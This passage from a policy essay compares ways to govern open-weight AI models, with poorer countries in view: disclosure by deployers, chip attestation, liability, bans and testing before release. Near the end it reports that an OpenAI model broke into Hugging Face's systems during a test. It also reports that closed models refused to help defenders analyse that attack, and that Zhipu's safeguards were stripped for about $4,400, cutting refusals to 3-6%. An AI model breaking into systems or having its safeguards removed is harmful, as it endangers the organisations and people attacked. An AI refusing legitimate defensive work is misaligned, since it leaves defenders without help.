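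A health regulator would want the same information about every model, wherever it came from, since Llama and Gemma can give wrong doses too. The form would also have to require each model's name. When the Trump administration was considering a rule on disclosing Chinese models, Airbnb said it used "only a limited number" of them, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, but did not name them.

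### Whether a poorer state could do this

The House committees investigated for seven months, holding classified briefings and closed meetings with federal agencies and AI developers. Tanzania's health regulator could not examine its country's whole economy that way, and it would have little influence over a foreign company such as Airbnb.

A government could start with organisations it pays or licenses. A ministry can ask for a bill of materials when it buys software and reject bids that leave it out. A health or banking regulator can add the same questions to the forms that hospitals and banks already submit. If 50 large organisations each returned a list and an official spent two days on each, checking them all would take 100 days, less than half a working year. In a small economy, those 50 organisations may also serve a larger share of the country's AI users than 50 companies would in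 the United States.

Some answers would be wrong, because a clinic may have bought its assistant from a reseller who does not know which model it uses, and a foreign supplier may refuse to say. In suspicious cases, the regulator could ask for the files and run lineage tests on them. It would still miss a pharmacist who runs a model on a laptop. It also should not use DoorDash's $5,000 threshold, because a clinic that runs a compressed model on a computer it already owns would never reach that amount.

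A poorer state also has more to lose by waiting. The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. The comparison applies better to tracing than to replacement, because models are easier to replace than network equipment. DoorDash, for example, could switch models for most of its uses almost immediately. But a ministry cannot replace a faulty model unless it knows which of its products contain it.

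### Whether restrictions hide use

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models can make AI less safe. Most countries lack the computing power to train advanced models, so downloading one is among the few ways they can have independent AI. If governments block downloads without offering a supervised alternative, people who still want the models may turn to informal copies, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation. Authorities would then see less of how the models are used than before.

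Gomes cites some evidence of this kind of evasion. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. These examples concern chips and chatbots, so they do not show how many people would keep using an open-weight model after a ban.

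The effect of a ban depends heavily on how many organisations stop using the model. Suppose 1,000 organisations use it, 600 through cloud companies that a regulator can inspect and 400 on their own machines, which it cannot. If half of them stop after a ban and only 50 of the remaining 500 are visible, hidden use rises from 400 to 450, as Gomes predicts, although total use halves. If 700 stop instead, hidden use cannot exceed 300. Whether a ban makes people safer also depends on who stops, and the most dangerous users are probably the least likely to obey.

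Governments could combine restrictions on open-weight models with subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more use where someone can audit it. Gomes prefers to let the weights circulate and put the controls in the chips.

### Whether chip controls could reach a phone

Gomes's proposal relies on attestation, in which a chip proves what it is running. In a simple version:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip.
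2. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software and the model's weights and signs it with the key.
3. An inspector, or another computer, checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved models.
4. The chip limits the speed of any large job that lacks an approved signature.

An international body with functions like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Gomes acknowledges unsolved problems with older hardware, large-scale attestation and civil liberties.

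Attaching a duty to hardware could work for the largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, because few companies make or operate the machines that can run them. But the governments of the United States and China would have most of the influence over the chips, so Tanzania would again depend on those governments.

A limit on computing speed would not work for phones. A 2-billion-parameter model performs about 4 billion operations for each token, so at ten tokens a second it needs 40 billion operations a second. That is about 1/25,000 of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100. Any limit low enough to cover the model would also cover ordinary games and photo software.

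Phones could instead be built to run only weights on an approved list. But every fine-tuned version has a new hash, so Sunbird would need approval for each update of Sunflower, and the firm would need it for each update of its assistant. Phones already in use would lack the necessary chips, and people often keep phones for years or buy them second-hand, so the cassava app in East Africa would keep running as before.

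Hardware controls may also reach fewer models over time. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A capability that needs a data centre now may need only a cheap computer in a few years.

Tse and colleagues mention the related idea of encrypting the weights so that a processor can run or modify them only with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this for the most advanced models. If it worked, the model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because whoever held the keys could cut off a ministry or clinic.

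### Liability for commercial distributors

Under a liability rule, no one has to track the model in advance. If the medicines assistant gives a wrong dose and a patient falls ill, the patient can claim compensation from the company that sold it. The rule could cover anyone who earns money by distributing a model, including inference companies and phone makers that install one, but not volunteers who share copies for free.

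The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, is a partial example. Gomes notes that deployers of modified models can be liable under it. The directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product and sells it is still responsible for the product.

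Exempting non-commercial releases makes sense. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a commentary in favour of open models, argues that liability for other people's misuse burdens open developers more because they cannot control what happens to their weights. A seller at least chooses the model, the customers and the product's instructions. Sellers who expect to pay for errors also have a reason to find out which model they are using and to install fixes.

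The cost of liability could still ruin a small firm. If the firm in Dar es Salaam charged 20 clinics $50 a month each, it would earn $12,000 a year, and a single $30,000 claim would take two and a half years' revenue. Firms could share the risk through insurance. A government could also cap liability for firms that tested their product and disclosed its parent model, though patients with serious injuries might then not be fully compensated.

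Liability also fails when nobody recognises the harm or can identify who caused it. A patient may never learn that software suggested a harmful dose, and cannot sue an anonymous person who altered the model. Liability encourages legitimate businesses to be careful but does little about deliberate misuse.

### The case for leaving some use untracked

Some people value open-weight models because authorities cannot see all their uses. Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, gives the example of a dissident planning a protest on a laptop. If she asks a hosted model for help, the company running it can read her questions and a government can demand them, whereas questions to a model she runs locally stay on her laptop. Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to run the personal assistants that activists need.

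This is a serious objection to any system that records everyone who downloads or runs a model, since the record would be available to whichever government was in power. It is a much weaker objection to asking a hospital which model it uses for prescriptions, because disclosure rules for organisations can exclude private users.

AI Frontiers defends open release on the grounds of competition and independence. It argues that if the best models stay closed, businesses and public agencies will have to rent essential technology from a handful of companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It wants governments to permit open release by default and restrict it only when the risk is unacceptable and cheaper measures would not reduce it. Others can also reduce the risk. For instance, banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders.

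Openness can also help defenders. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but the models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which let it respond. Nvidia, which promotes open models, gave this account, and the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported it, so both had reasons to publicise it. It still shows how a closed model's safeguards can block a defender.

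### The case for keeping some models closed

For cyberattacks, it is no longer convincing to argue, as AI Frontiers did in August 2025, that even the best models give malicious users only negligible advantages. The House committees cite an American developer's September 2026 assessment of the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). The developer found that the model could build complete cyber exploits without human help, about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing Zhipu's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and reduced the refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, according to Bot Mutiny.

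Attackers have also used such models. The committees describe public reports that somebody used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

Zhang explains that this may favour attackers for now, because an attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to protect everything. Developers cannot take back published weights, so withholding them is one of the strongest safeguards available, but governments have not defined what should trigger it.

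One developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model soon after. But even a delay of a few months can help if defenders use it to fix their systems. The benefit would be smaller in countries where hospitals and banks take longer than that to install updates. Punishing the developer is no substitute for restraint. Unlike most Chinese model developers, Zhipu is on the US Entity List, but anyone can still download its weights.

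The two sides partly agree. AI Frontiers would accept a requirement for independent evaluation before release if necessary, and Özcan and colleagues support open release when the evidence shows that the risks are under control. But when the tests are inconclusive, AI Frontiers would let the developer publish the weights, while Özcan and colleagues would have it wait. Tests cannot prove that a model is safe, so results for the most capable models may often be inconclusive.

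If Moonshot kept its largest models closed, the clinic in Dar es Salaam would lose little at first, because it could never run a model with 3 trillion parameters. It could lose more later, since developers use large open models to make better small ones. A rule that restricted only the most dangerous models, and let their developers publish smaller versions that passed the tests, would preserve much of the benefit of open models.

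### How the options compare

Disclosure by deployers and public buyers looks like the best place for a lower-income country's government to start. The government can require it without help from the United States or China, and it costs small firms little. Disclosure lets a regulator know whom to warn, though it does not make a model safer by itself. Only testing before release can build protection into every faithful copy, and to get that testing, the government would have to persuade the countries where the developers are based.

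| Duty | Reach | Sight | Effect on a copy already offline | Cost to the firm in Dar es Salaam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Large developers, mostly under foreign law | None after release | Keeps whatever protection is in the weights, until someone changes them | None, if limited to advanced models |
| Monitoring by the releaser | The same developers | Public derivatives and reported incidents | None, unless the user installs a repair | Very low |
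| Hosting platforms | A few companies, mainly American and Chinese | Uploads and downloads | None, though warnings may reach some users | Low, unless identity checks block its downloads |
| Cloud and inference companies | Identifiable companies, usually abroad | Customers and amount of use | None | Low for basic terms, higher if full checks raise prices |
| Disclosure by deployers and public buyers | Local organisations | Good for those that answer accurately | None directly, but makes targeted warnings possible | An hour or two for each product, plus updates |
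| Hardware controls | A few chipmakers, mostly under foreign law | Large models in data centres | Almost none on phones and ordinary computers | Low for existing devices, high if every new version needs approval |
| Liability for commercial distributors | Sellers with a local presence or assets | Only after somebody reports harm | Indirect, by giving sellers a reason to test and repair | Potentially ruinous without insurance or a cap |
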